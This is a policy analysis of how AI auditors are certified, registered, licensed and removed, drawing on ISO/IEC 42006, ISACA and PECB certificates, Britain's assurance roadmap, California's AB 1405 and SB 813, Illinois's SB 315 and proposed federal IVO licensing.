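The strictest of these requirements concern conflicts of interest. An audit firm may not advise the companies it certifies on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It may teach public courses if it uses only generic material. A more general standard, which the checklist also reproduces, recommends keeping individuals who have advised a client off that client's audits for at least two years.

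The firm also needs insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. A firm that audits a leading AI developer could therefore need a very large policy. Small non-profit evaluators might struggle to afford this if lawmakers applied the same rule to them.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for audit teams as well as individual auditors, since one person may not have all the necessary skills. Every auditor must be able to apply some knowledge of AI and of auditing, but only the team as a whole needs technical knowledge of the client's field. The team must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. The people who review audit reports and hear appeals need similar knowledge. A personal certificate cannot show whether a whole team meets these requirements, so someone also has to check the firm.

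In September 2025, UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, was close to accrediting the first seven organisations to certify AI management systems, and another 12 had applied. One of the seven was Schellman, the audit firm that Desai runs. As part of its assessment, UKAS was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India.

### How a holder can lose a certificate

Much of ISACA's written policy on revocation is about training hours and fees. Someone who doesn't meet the AAIA requirements loses the certificate, and under ISACA's *Continuing Professional Education (CPE) Policy* (2026) she must pass the exam again and reapply. She can also appeal for reinstatement. If ISACA reinstates her more than 60 days after the revocation, it may charge her $50 on top of any fees she owes.

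Every year, ISACA checks the training records of a random sample of certificate holders. Unlike the researchers in Gujarat, it does not check the audits themselves, so an AAIA holder could pass every ISACA check while doing careless audits.

ISACA relies on complaints to catch bad work. Its *Code of Professional Ethics* requires certificate holders to accept only work they can expect to do competently and to disclose any significant fact whose omission might distort their results. Both duties would apply to an AI auditor who softened a report. Anyone who witnesses a violation can report it, and ISACA may investigate and discipline the holder, though the code doesn't specify the penalties.

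Keeping the AAIA also depends on disciplinary decisions by other bodies. ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?* says holders must keep the qualification they used to apply. If an American accountant qualified through her state licence and the state revoked it, she would lose her AAIA too. Losing it could take a long time if the state acted as slowly as Colorado did with Benjamin Borgers.

PECB suspends a certificate holder for 12 months if she has not reported enough hours or paid her fees by the end of the three-year cycle. During that time she may not promote her certificate. If she catches up, PECB reinstates her. Otherwise it can revoke the certificate, and she must stop calling herself certified.

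PECB can also suspend a certificate holder as soon as it receives "excessive or serious complaints", and the suspension lasts until it finishes investigating. It can also suspend holders who deliberately misuse its logo or who request a suspension themselves. Whatever the reason, the holder has at most 12 months to resolve the issue.

Suspending an auditor immediately protects her clients if she is dishonest, but a company that disliked an honest report could use a complaint to get the auditor suspended. In American accounting, PCAOB penalties are normally delayed during an appeal, so a dishonest auditor may keep working in the meantime. A certification body could reduce both risks by suspending auditors early only when there is good evidence of serious harm, and then deciding the case quickly.

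PECB can revoke a certificate without first suspending it if the holder breaches its code of ethics, misrepresents what the certificate covers or breaks any other PECB rule, or for "any other reasons that PECB deems appropriate". That last ground lets PECB deal with misconduct nobody foresaw, but auditors cannot know in advance what it forbids. Incompetent auditing is not a separate ground, so PECB would have to treat it as a breach of its code or use the catch-all. The rules allow complaints and appeals, but they do not mention reprimands or retraining, or specify when someone who has lost a certificate may apply again.

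The rules for certified data scientists in the American Statistical Association's *Disciplinary Matters* give the accused more protection. The association notifies her of the complaint and lets her respond. A committee then makes a preliminary investigation and can clear her. If it doesn't, the board takes legal advice and then clears her, advises her, warns her, or revokes her certificate for a set period, which most professions would call a suspension.

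She has 30 days to appeal, but the appeal goes to the board's own executive committee, so some of the same people may judge her twice. The grounds for discipline are also narrow: breaking membership rules, giving incorrect information in an application, and wilfully harming the association or the profession. It would be hard to discipline someone for honest but incompetent work under any of these.

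When the association revokes a certificate, it removes the person's name from its list and makes no other public report. IEEE's public registry, which contains about 240 entries, similarly has no column for people who have lost the certificate. A client who searched for a former holder would find nothing, just as if that person had never applied.

There appears to be no published case of ISACA revoking an AAIA. This is only weak evidence that ISACA tolerates bad auditors, because the certificate is less than two years old and ISACA may have acted privately. But an auditor tempted to hide a fault has no public example of someone losing an AAIA for doing so.

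### Why revocation deters so little when the work is not reserved

An invented example shows how little an auditor may have to lose. Suppose she finds a serious fault in an AI system, and the developer hints that a clean report would win her another contract, worth £30,000 to her. On money alone, a false report pays if:

gain from the false report > chance of being caught × income lost

An auditor who loses a voluntary certificate can keep auditing, but some clients leave. Suppose losing them costs her £10,000 a year for three years, until she replaces them. If the work were legally reserved for certified auditors, she would have to change jobs. Suppose that would cost her £40,000 a year for ten years.

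| | Income lost if caught | Expected loss at a 5% chance | Expected loss at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary certificate | £30,000 | £1,500 | £6,000 |
| Reserved work | £400,000 | £20,000 | £80,000 |

With a voluntary certificate, the false report pays at either chance of being caught, and she would break even only if she were certain to be caught. With reserved work, she would break even at a 7.5 per cent chance of being caught (30,000 ÷ 400,000). Lying still pays at a 5 per cent chance, so reserving the work would not be enough unless someone also checked the audits.

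The example leaves out lawsuits, reputation and conscience, and many auditors would refuse the offer whatever the odds. Reputation matters most here because a certification body can affect it. If the body published its reasons for revoking a certificate, the auditor might lose most of her clients instead of a few. The American Statistical Association weakens its penalty by keeping revocations quiet.

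Customers could also make a certificate more valuable without a new law. *One year on* (2026), by the British technology trade body techUK, reports that investors, insurers and procurement teams increasingly want evidence of AI assurance. If they accepted reports only from certified auditors, losing certification would harm an auditor much more. A compulsory register, such as California's planned registry of AI auditors, could have a similar effect if people removed from it had to stop work.

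### Why Britain chose to start with individuals

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individuals (professionalisation), creating a quality mark for particular processes such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms.

The government chose professionalisation first because it thought the market was not mature enough for the other two. Many technical standards for AI were new or unfinished. A quality mark might imply that experts agreed on a method when they didn't, and it could make firms slower to adopt a better method. It could also be expensive. The roadmap cites a survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying cybersecurity products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms had opted out because of the cost.

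Accreditation was difficult for a different reason. Assurance firms' services vary so much that it would be hard to write one set of requirements for all of them.

Much the same could be said about certifying individuals, because an exam also depends on some agreement about what good work is. The lack of such agreement was the ACM's objection to licensing software engineers. The government partly accepted this argument. It said that creating a regulator and a professional standard immediately might be premature, and planned to start with a code of ethics and a skills framework. Certification could follow, perhaps beginning with auditors, because auditing is more mature than other kinds of assurance.

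This order makes sense if the skills framework is specific enough to base an exam on. If it stays general, the government will only have postponed deciding what to examine.

The government also found it difficult to judge the quality of the certificates already on the market, none of which came from an organisation accredited by UKAS. A certificate without UKAS accreditation may still be good, since its issuer may be accredited in another country, but British employers had no domestic check to rely on. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that assurance firms trained their AI auditors in-house because outside courses were expensive and lacked practical value.

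The roadmap cites the UK Cyber Security Council as an example of how to build a profession. Cybersecurity had no universal professional standards, so the council wrote a general standard of competence and commitment and defined specialisms within the field. Employers can use these to find someone with the skills they need. AI assurance could follow the same pattern, with auditing as its first specialism. The roadmap offers less guidance on removing professionals than on admitting them, because it does not discuss how the council deals with people who do bad work.

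### The consortium's first year

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026 for an initial period of one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what it should produce in that time:

- a framework of the skills that AI assurance professionals need
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration
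- requirements for the information that auditors should receive from the companies they assess
- recommendations on data standards and on making British professional standards compatible with those abroad
- recommendations on how the profession should grow and win formal recognition

As part of the last task, the consortium will consider whether to certify people or register them, and how to treat internal as well as third-party assurance. Its decisions could determine whether an AI developer's own safety engineers can belong to the profession.

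The list does not include a procedure for complaints or for removing people from a register. BCS says the code should cover independence and accountability, and that a register is a likely way for people to show they follow it. Someone will then have to decide what to do about people who break the code. If the operator of the British register could not remove them, it would have less power over a bad auditor than PECB already has over its certificate holders.

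Several members have an interest in the result. BCS had already called for AI assurance professionals to register. The British Standards Institution sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets, and UKAS accredits certification bodies. techUK leads a separate industry advisory group. These organisations know the subject well, but they may prefer a scheme that creates business for them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, has less to gain commercially.

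The public seems to favour registration. In a YouGov survey of over 2,000 British adults, 82 per cent said IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards, according to the Engineering Council's *Industry news*. However, the survey was done for BCS, and people can easily support a register when they haven't been told what it costs or whether it works.

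*AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, the professional body for IT, said four in five of its members wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI. She argued that a professional must sometimes challenge something "even if doing so is awkward". A code of ethics could help an auditor do that by giving her a rule to cite to the developer, though she might still lose the contract.

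In September 2026, techUK said the code, the skills framework and the work on information access were still under way. The consortium does not appear to have published any of them since, though its first year runs until June 2027. Britain's National Physical Laboratory has set up a Centre for AI Measurement to develop better ways of testing AI systems. If it succeeds, a future disciplinary panel would have a firmer standard for judging whether an auditor had tested a system competently.

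## California's registry of AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI in California. From January 2029, AB 1405 (chapter 178 of the year's statutes) forbids anyone to carry out certain AI audits without registering with the state. SB 813 (chapter 179) creates a voluntary status for organisations that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Auditors can lose their registration or this status, but neither law sets out how to regain either. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

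### Which audits require registration

AB 1405, as enacted, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open the registry (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. California already requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework. Someone who audits a developer's procedures for following its framework would probably have to register, but someone who tests whether a model can break into a computer network probably would not, because that tests the model, not the controls around it. ProPublica's reporters would apparently not have to register either, since they studied the COMPAS software's predictions and did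 not audit its maker's controls.

The enacted definition includes both audits required by state statute and voluntary audits. Earlier drafts covered only the required ones, which would have given the registry little use, because in August 2026 no California law yet required private companies to have their AI independently audited.

Both firms and individuals can register, but the law seems to be written mainly for firms. Applicants give a business name, and the independence rules refer to a registered auditor "assigning" individuals to an audit, so a firm's employees appear to work under its registration without their own entries. A developer's own safety engineers probably don't need to register either, because the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses AI on behalf of a third party. But the ban applies to any "person", so the agency may need to clarify this in its regulations.

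### What auditors must disclose, and what nobody checks

An applicant must give the agency:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services, in up to 500 words
- a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid

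The agency publishes this information, and the auditor must update it within 90 days of any important change. AB 1405 does not require the agency to verify any of it. Applicants take no exam, need no minimum experience and submit no past work. California's registry therefore grants exclusive rights like those of the British dentists' register, with entry requirements like those of the list of Washington lobbyists.

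Once an audit begins, the law does require the registered auditor to make sure that the people working on it have the necessary knowledge and skills between them, including any specialist expertise. The rule is sensible, but the agency will usually learn of a breach only if someone complains.

The registry must carry a prominent statement that registration is not an endorsement by the state. Auditors must display their registration number on every advertisement for covered audits, and some clients will probably take an official number as a sign of quality despite the disclaimer.

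Legislators weakened the disclosure rules shortly before passing the bill. Earlier versions required auditors to describe their methods in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether the methods met recognised standards, and to provide documents supporting any claims about accuracy. Under the enacted version, two auditors could cite the same international standard and leave a client with little idea of how either one works. Auditors may also redact trade secrets.

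### The audit report and its signature

A registered auditor must give the auditee a report on the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them. The report must suggest remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate, and state whether the auditee has followed its own safety standards. It must also disclose what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. METR voluntarily made a similar disclosure about Anthropic's redactions.

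The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit met the law's requirements. Earlier versions of the law required a signature from "each auditor". The final version requires one only from "the AI auditor", which can be a company, so a firm could apparently sign without naming the person who led the work. This is weaker than the engineer's seal, which made Jack Gillum personally answerable for the Hyatt's structural drawings. The agency could fix this by requiring a named lead auditor, if its power to make regulations extends that far.

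Auditors must keep their reports and supporting evidence for at least ten years. An investigator could use these records to find out which tests an auditor really ran, as the SEC did with the copied files at BF Borgers. But AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the reports or send them to the state.

### How the 12-month employment limits shrank

The Assembly first passed AB 1405 in June 2025, and the bill then stalled in the Senate for a year. On 25 August 2026, five days before the final votes, senators rewrote much of it, including the rules on independence.

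| | July 2025 version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | None allowed except the audit fee | None that would reasonably be expected to impair independence; a reasonable fee is not a conflict in itself |
| Working for the auditee before the audit | Banned for 12 months, whatever the job | Banned for 12 months if the job involved material responsibility for, or participation in, what is being audited |
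| Working for the auditee after the audit | Banned for 12 months | No waiting period, but no seeking or discussing a job while taking part in the audit |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | Banned |

The narrower rule on past employment is reasonable because someone who left a developer's payroll department six months ago has little reason to defend its safeguards. The engineer who built those safeguards has to wait a year under either version.

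Dropping the limit on future employment is harder to defend. An auditor can now open job talks with the developer as soon as the audit ends, and may have had that job in mind throughout. A 12-month wait would have reduced the incentive to go easy on the developer. It would also have kept some people out of work they wanted. California generally refuses to enforce agreements that do this, so the earlier draft had to override that rule expressly.

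The change to the wording on financial ties made the rule looser in some ways and stricter in others. The July 2025 wording might have disqualified an auditor over a few shares in a pension fund, but it didn't cover friendships and business relationships, which the enacted wording can. The agency may also adopt further professional standards on independence. It might use this power to bring back a cooling-off period, though someone would probably object that legislators deliberately removed it.

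### How an auditor could be removed

Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate and obtain whatever information it reasonably needs. A violation of AB 1405 is grounds for removing the auditor from the registry and for referring the case to the state's Attorney General or another enforcement authority.

The power to investigate depends on receiving a report, and the law provides for no routine inspections. This is a serious weakness because few people are in a position to complain. The auditee sees the audit report but has little reason to object if it is lenient, and people harmed by the AI system may never know it was audited. Gujarat's old audit system had the same weakness.

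The most useful complaints will therefore probably come from the audit firm's own staff, and AB 1405 gives them some protection. A firm may not use employment contracts or other means to stop employees from reporting its violations to the agency, the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and it may not retaliate against those who do. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the firm is breaking the law. This protection covers only disclosures about the audit firm, so an auditor who discovers that the developer is hiding a danger would have to rely on other laws for protection.

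Before removing an auditor, the agency must give written notice of the reasons and "a reasonable opportunity to cure or contest the removal". The agency decides what form this opportunity takes, such as a hearing or an exchange of letters. AB 1405 contains no right of appeal, though an auditor could probably still challenge the decision in court under the state's general law.

The opportunity to cure a violation suits minor faults better than serious ones. Submitting contact details late and inventing a test result are both violations, so both are grounds for removal. A firm can quickly fix its contact details, but it is unclear how it could cure an invented result. The law makes no exception for dishonesty, and it provides no reprimand, fine or suspension for cases in between.

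AB 1405 also leaves open whether a removed auditor can register again, after how long and on what conditions. It does not stop the owners of a removed firm from registering a new company, or the firm's employees from moving to another registered firm. The agency has until 2029 to fill these gaps through regulations.

The ban has a gap because the powers to investigate, remove and refer apply only to registered auditors, and the law sets no specific penalty for auditing without registration. If a removed auditor kept doing covered audits, prosecutors would have to use another law against her. Removal would not stop her from testing models or doing other work that falls outside the definition of a covered audit.

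### A separate route for accountants

Certified public accountants and accounting firms must register like other AI auditors, but they can follow their own profession's rules in place of most of AB 1405's. If they comply with California's accountancy law and the AICPA's ethics code and standards, they automatically satisfy the rules on independence and competence. They also satisfy the rules on reports if the report covers the required subjects.

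Complaints against accountants are also handled differently. If the agency determines that an accountant in good standing has violated AB 1405, it must notify her and the California Board of Accountancy. The board then investigates under its usual procedures and tells the agency what it found and did. The wording is awkward, because the agency has to determine that a violation occurred before the board investigates it. It is also unclear whether the agency could remove the accountant from the registry if the board decided to take no action.

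Under this route, an accountant who signs a false AI audit has much more to lose than a computer scientist who does the same. The computer scientist can lose her registration, and with it the right to do one kind of audit, while the accountant can lose the licence on which her whole career depends. But the accountant's case goes through an established disciplinary process, run by people who know how to judge an audit file. They may know much less about AI, so they could be good at spotting missing evidence but poor at recognising a badly chosen test.

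The Board of Accountancy opposed an earlier version of the bill, warning that audits would be inconsistent and that two regulators might oversee the same people. The special route reduces the overlap, but it may make audits even less consistent because it applies different rules to accountants.

### How SB 813 designates expert organisations

SB 813 covers organisations that can assess an AI system's risks directly. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), defines an independent verification organisation (IVO) as an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing those risks and identifying suitable metrics and methods. Anthropic, which supported both bills, likewise said that AI audits check internal controls, while IVOs have the skill to assess the models.

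By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish its criteria and application requirements. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and any documents the agency needs to check that the application is accurate. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical experts and can manage conflicts of interest. This is a real test of competence, which the registry lacks, but it tests the organisation rather than individual evaluators.

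An IVO must be free of control by the company it assesses. It may accept a fee at market rates from that company, but it may not accept any fee that depends on the result. The version of 24 August 2026 ruled out any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. Two days later, an amendment removed the word "financial" and expressly allowed market-rate fees. The agency must consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgement, so it could still count heavy dependence on one developer's fees against an applicant.

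Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant change in its governance or funding. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information if it explains why, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years.

LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) records that Virginia enacted a law in April under which a state agency licenses IVOs. That casts doubt on the claim by the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, that it is the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation.

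### Six matters to weigh before ending a designation

SB 813 also requires the agency to write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. These must take account of:

- failures to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- failure to keep adequate documentation
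- conduct that reasonably calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question
- lapses in cybersecurity

The list covers incompetence, misconduct and conflicts of interest, so it is much more informative than AB 1405, whose only ground is any violation. Cybersecurity belongs on the list because an evaluator may hold confidential details of a model's weaknesses, and an attacker could steal them more easily from the evaluator than from the developer. But these are matters for the agency to consider, and the statute doesn't specify how serious any of them must be before the agency acts. It also leaves notice, hearings, appeals and reinstatement to the agency.

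An IVO that lost its designation could still evaluate models, because SB 813 does not limit that work to designated organizations. It might also stay on the registry of auditors, since registration is separate from designation. As with the voluntary certificates, the loss would hurt the IVO only if clients or later laws required designation.

### What SB 813 lost on the way

SB 813 changed even more than AB 1405 did. In 2025 it would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model caused injury, an early draft gave the developer a defence to liability, while a later one had courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant to a lawsuit over such an injury but does not decide the case.

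By January 2026, the bill had come to centre on a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which would have designated the IVOs (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). Designations would have expired after three years. The commission could have revoked one early if the IVO's methods had become obsolete, or if an AI system it had verified caused a material harm of the type the IVO was meant to check for.

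Legislators were right to drop harm as a ground for revocation. A careful evaluator could have lost its designation after an unforeseeable accident, while a careless one with lucky clients kept its own. Missouri's rule for engineers was fairer because it was based on the work rather than the damage. Dropping obsolete methods as a ground is more regrettable, because the field changes so quickly. It is also a pity that the enacted law sets no expiry date for designations, since the proposed three-year limit would have made every IVO prove itself again.

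*SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes the bill's 16 June version. In that version, the commission would have had seven members, including the Attorney General, the president of the Board of Accountancy, and representatives of AI businesses, workers and civil society. It would have written two tiers of standards, the lower for ordinary auditors checking whether an AI system met California's legal requirements and the upper for IVOs judging whether a system went well beyond those requirements. The committee described IVOs as "effectively super-auditors".

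The June version also required the commission to write procedures for suspending or ending the registration of *any* AI auditor, based on the first five matters in the list above. On 24 August, amendments abolished the commission and passed its remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. They also limited the list to IVOs and added cybersecurity to it. As a result, the scheme for auditors whose work is reserved by law is less developed than the one for organisations with a voluntary designation. Its grounds for removal are vaguer, and it has no provision for suspension.

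The agency must now identify and consider existing standards when it sets its criteria, but SB 813 no longer requires any public body to write standards for AI audits. Working groups will advise the agency, and they must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology well, but their employers would benefit from criteria that are easy to meet.

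### The dispute over whether the laws came too early

The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued that AB 1405 was premature because the state was creating a mandatory audit regime before there were comprehensive standards, qualified auditors or clear oversight. They expected expensive and inconsistent audits that would damage trust in AI and auditing. They also complained that the bill had vague definitions and no meaningful professional requirements.

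The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, added that independent audits are not suited to every AI risk. It feared that a general framework for auditors would commit the state to audits before legislators had decided which problem to solve.

Supporters replied that the state should prepare before audits become compulsory. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, expected many companies to look for auditors for the first time because of new rules on risk assessment, and argued that a registry would let them compare qualifications in one place. Anthropic called the registry a "simple but important step" towards a supply of qualified auditors, though as a developer it would hire those auditors itself. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, responded to the lack of standards by arguing that IVOs could update their own standards faster than legislators could as the technology changed.

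Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, called AB 1405 and SB 813 complementary in its letter *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) Artificial intelligence* (2026). The letter is dated 22 June, when SB 813 still included its commission and AB 1405 still had its 12-month limits, so it is better evidence of support for the original plan than for what the governor signed.

The Chamber was wrong to describe AB 1405 as mandatory auditing, because the bill regulates auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. The Chamber's concern about standards was justified. The bill requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and where there are none, the agency will struggle to prove that an audit was incompetent. But the agency needs no technical standard to act on a forged record, a hidden conflict of interest or a missing file, so a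 registry that begins with those offences is not premature. The complaint about professional requirements was also fair, and the final amendments answered only part of it, by requiring auditors to staff each audit competently.

The Chamber's main worry about SB 813 was that separate Californian criteria would fragment international work on AI standards and burden small companies with overlapping audits. It also doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about every industry that uses AI. Abolishing the commission addressed that doubt but also removed the body that would have supplied the missing standards.

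### What the registry might cost

The usual estimate of the registry's cost, from the Government Operations Agency, is $5 million to $10 million a year. Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives this figure for the bill's 9 July 2025 version. Analysts repeated it in August 2026, but by then the bill also included a power to investigate auditors, so the real cost may be higher.

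The Assembly's appropriations committee expected SB 813 to have ongoing costs in the tens of millions of dollars, mostly for the commission. After the commission was dropped, legislative staff listed the cost as unknown.

AB 1405 lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through annual fees. If 200 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million a year, each would pay $25,000. With 1,000 auditors, the fee would fall to $5,000. A large accounting firm could easily afford either amount, but $25,000 could deter a small non-profit evaluator from registering. The agency does not have to recover all its costs from fees, and the legislature could cover part of them from general taxation.

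## Illinois and the United States Congress on who may audit an AI company

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the state will not license auditors or punish bad ones. California, by contrast, regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. In Congress, a draft from June 2026 and a bill from July would each require some auditors to get a federal licence, which the government could revoke. Neither had become law by early December.

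### What Illinois requires of an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits it requires start a year later. New York has a similar law, but it requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, according to Capitol News Illinois.

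The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and met its other duties, such as publishing a report on each new model. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough, so a developer could get a clean report by following a weak one.

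The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of the most advanced models. The developer chooses the auditor, and no official checks the auditor's competence first. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The law has no specific rule about former employees or about auditing one's own work, though the word "independent" may exclude the worst cases.

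The audit report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material departures
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- a list of everyone who worked on the audit
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people had
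- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The signature rule is stricter than California's, which apparently lets a firm sign without naming anyone. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but names would rarely qualify as either, so the public could usually find out who signed.

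Illinois does not license lead auditors. The law's fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to developers. The state keeps no list of approved auditors, and the law gives it no power to suspend or ban an auditor.

Proving that an audit was bad could also be difficult. In Illinois, developers may stop auditors from copying, keeping or removing documents, and the law doesn't require auditors to keep their working papers. An investigator might therefore find that only the developer still has the evidence. California requires auditors to keep it for ten years.

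Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, compared it to government safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel. The comparison is a good argument for audits, but those safeguards also include licensing people, such as pilots and many electricians.

### How a firm would get a federal licence

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. The draft and the bill both use California's term, IVO, for the bodies they would license.

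An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would prescribe and check corrective action. The FRONTIER Act also requires the plan to name any subcontractors and give the technical qualifications of the people who would do the work. Neither text requires an exam or minimum years of experience.

Before granting a licence, the government would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. It would also have to find every part of the plan "adequate to ensure" that the models the IVO assessed reached acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Both texts define acceptable levels as benefits outweighing the catastrophic risk. Read literally, no applicant could meet this standard, because no method of testing can ensure that a model is safe. Officials would probably have to interpret it loosely to license anyone.

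Both texts leave most of the conflict-of-interest rules to regulations, which must require IVOs to report their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The developer would still choose its IVO, so the IVO would have the same reason to be lenient as the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants licences | The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
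| Which developers must hire an IVO | Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
| When the duty begins | One year after the law passes | One year after the government licenses an IVO that has room for a client |
| How often the IVO reports | Every six months | At least every six months |
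| Powers over a licensed IVO | Suspend, revoke or "otherwise discipline" | Revoke, with corrective action under regulations |
| How long the scheme lasts | Three years, unless Congress renews it | No end date |

The FRONTIER Act also splits the work in two. A licensed IVO would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards were adequate. A separate auditor, who would not need a licence, would check each year whether the developer had followed its own framework. The rules for this auditor match those of Illinois almost word for word and would apply to any developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. The June draft gave both jobs to the IVO.

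The sponsors say they chose this tiered approach because developers differ in size and risk. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), cosponsor Scott Franklin said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". The approach would also need fewer licensed firms, which matters because qualified evaluators are scarce. This scarcity also makes it sensible to wait until an IVO has room for a client before requiring a developer to hire one. Under the June draft, developers might have been legally required to hire an IVO before any existed.

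### When the government would revoke a licence

Under both texts, the regulations must require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if it finds that:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate
- the IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work
- a change has compromised its independence from the AI industry
- models it verified have failed to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation
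- new technology has made its methods obsolete
- it has failed to comply with its legal obligations

The June draft adds a catch-all for any other finding that the IVO cannot do its job.

The last ground on the shared list is too harsh because it covers any failure to comply, however minor. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO has seven days to give its opinion on a developer's plan to fix a problem. Giving the opinion a day late would be a failure to comply, and the government would apparently have to revoke the IVO's licence. With only a handful of IVOs available, officials might avoid finding that an IVO had failed to comply, and then a minor violation would have no consequence.

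The June draft reduces this problem by expressly allowing suspension and other discipline, which the FRONTIER Act does not. Regulations under the Act must specify when an IVO has to take corrective action or lose its licence, so the Under Secretary could probably order retraining or closer supervision. But an IVO might challenge a suspension in court, arguing that Congress had not authorised it.

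California's legislators considered revoking an IVO's standing when a model it had verified caused harm, then dropped the idea. Both federal texts include a similar provision, but neither requires that the model caused harm. Under the June draft, an IVO could lose its licence over a dangerous model even if it had warned about the danger. The FRONTIER Act makes an exception if the IVO reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer failed to carry it out. The exception is an improvement, but it doesn't protect a careful IVO that missed a fault nobody could have found at the time.

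Obsolete methods, a ground California also dropped, are a better reason to act. But revocation seems excessive if the firm could update its tests within a few months.

Both texts provide for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences, but neither gives an IVO that loses its licence a hearing, an appeal or a way to regain it. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, if the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order against a developer's model, the developer can apply for a hearing and get a decision within 30 days. General federal law would give IVOs some protection, because an agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before revoking the licence, unless the violation was wilful or public safety requires faster action.

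The IVO's lead partner must sign each report and certify that it is accurate, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the work followed the regulations. But the licence belongs to the IVO, and neither text expressly allows the government to bar the partner from moving to another IVO.

### Whether evaluators should need a licence at all

Anthropic has supported different approaches to licensing evaluators. In June 2026, it published a policy framework that suggested exploring a licensing system for them. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under that draft, evaluators would not need a licence. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since the framework only suggested exploring the idea.

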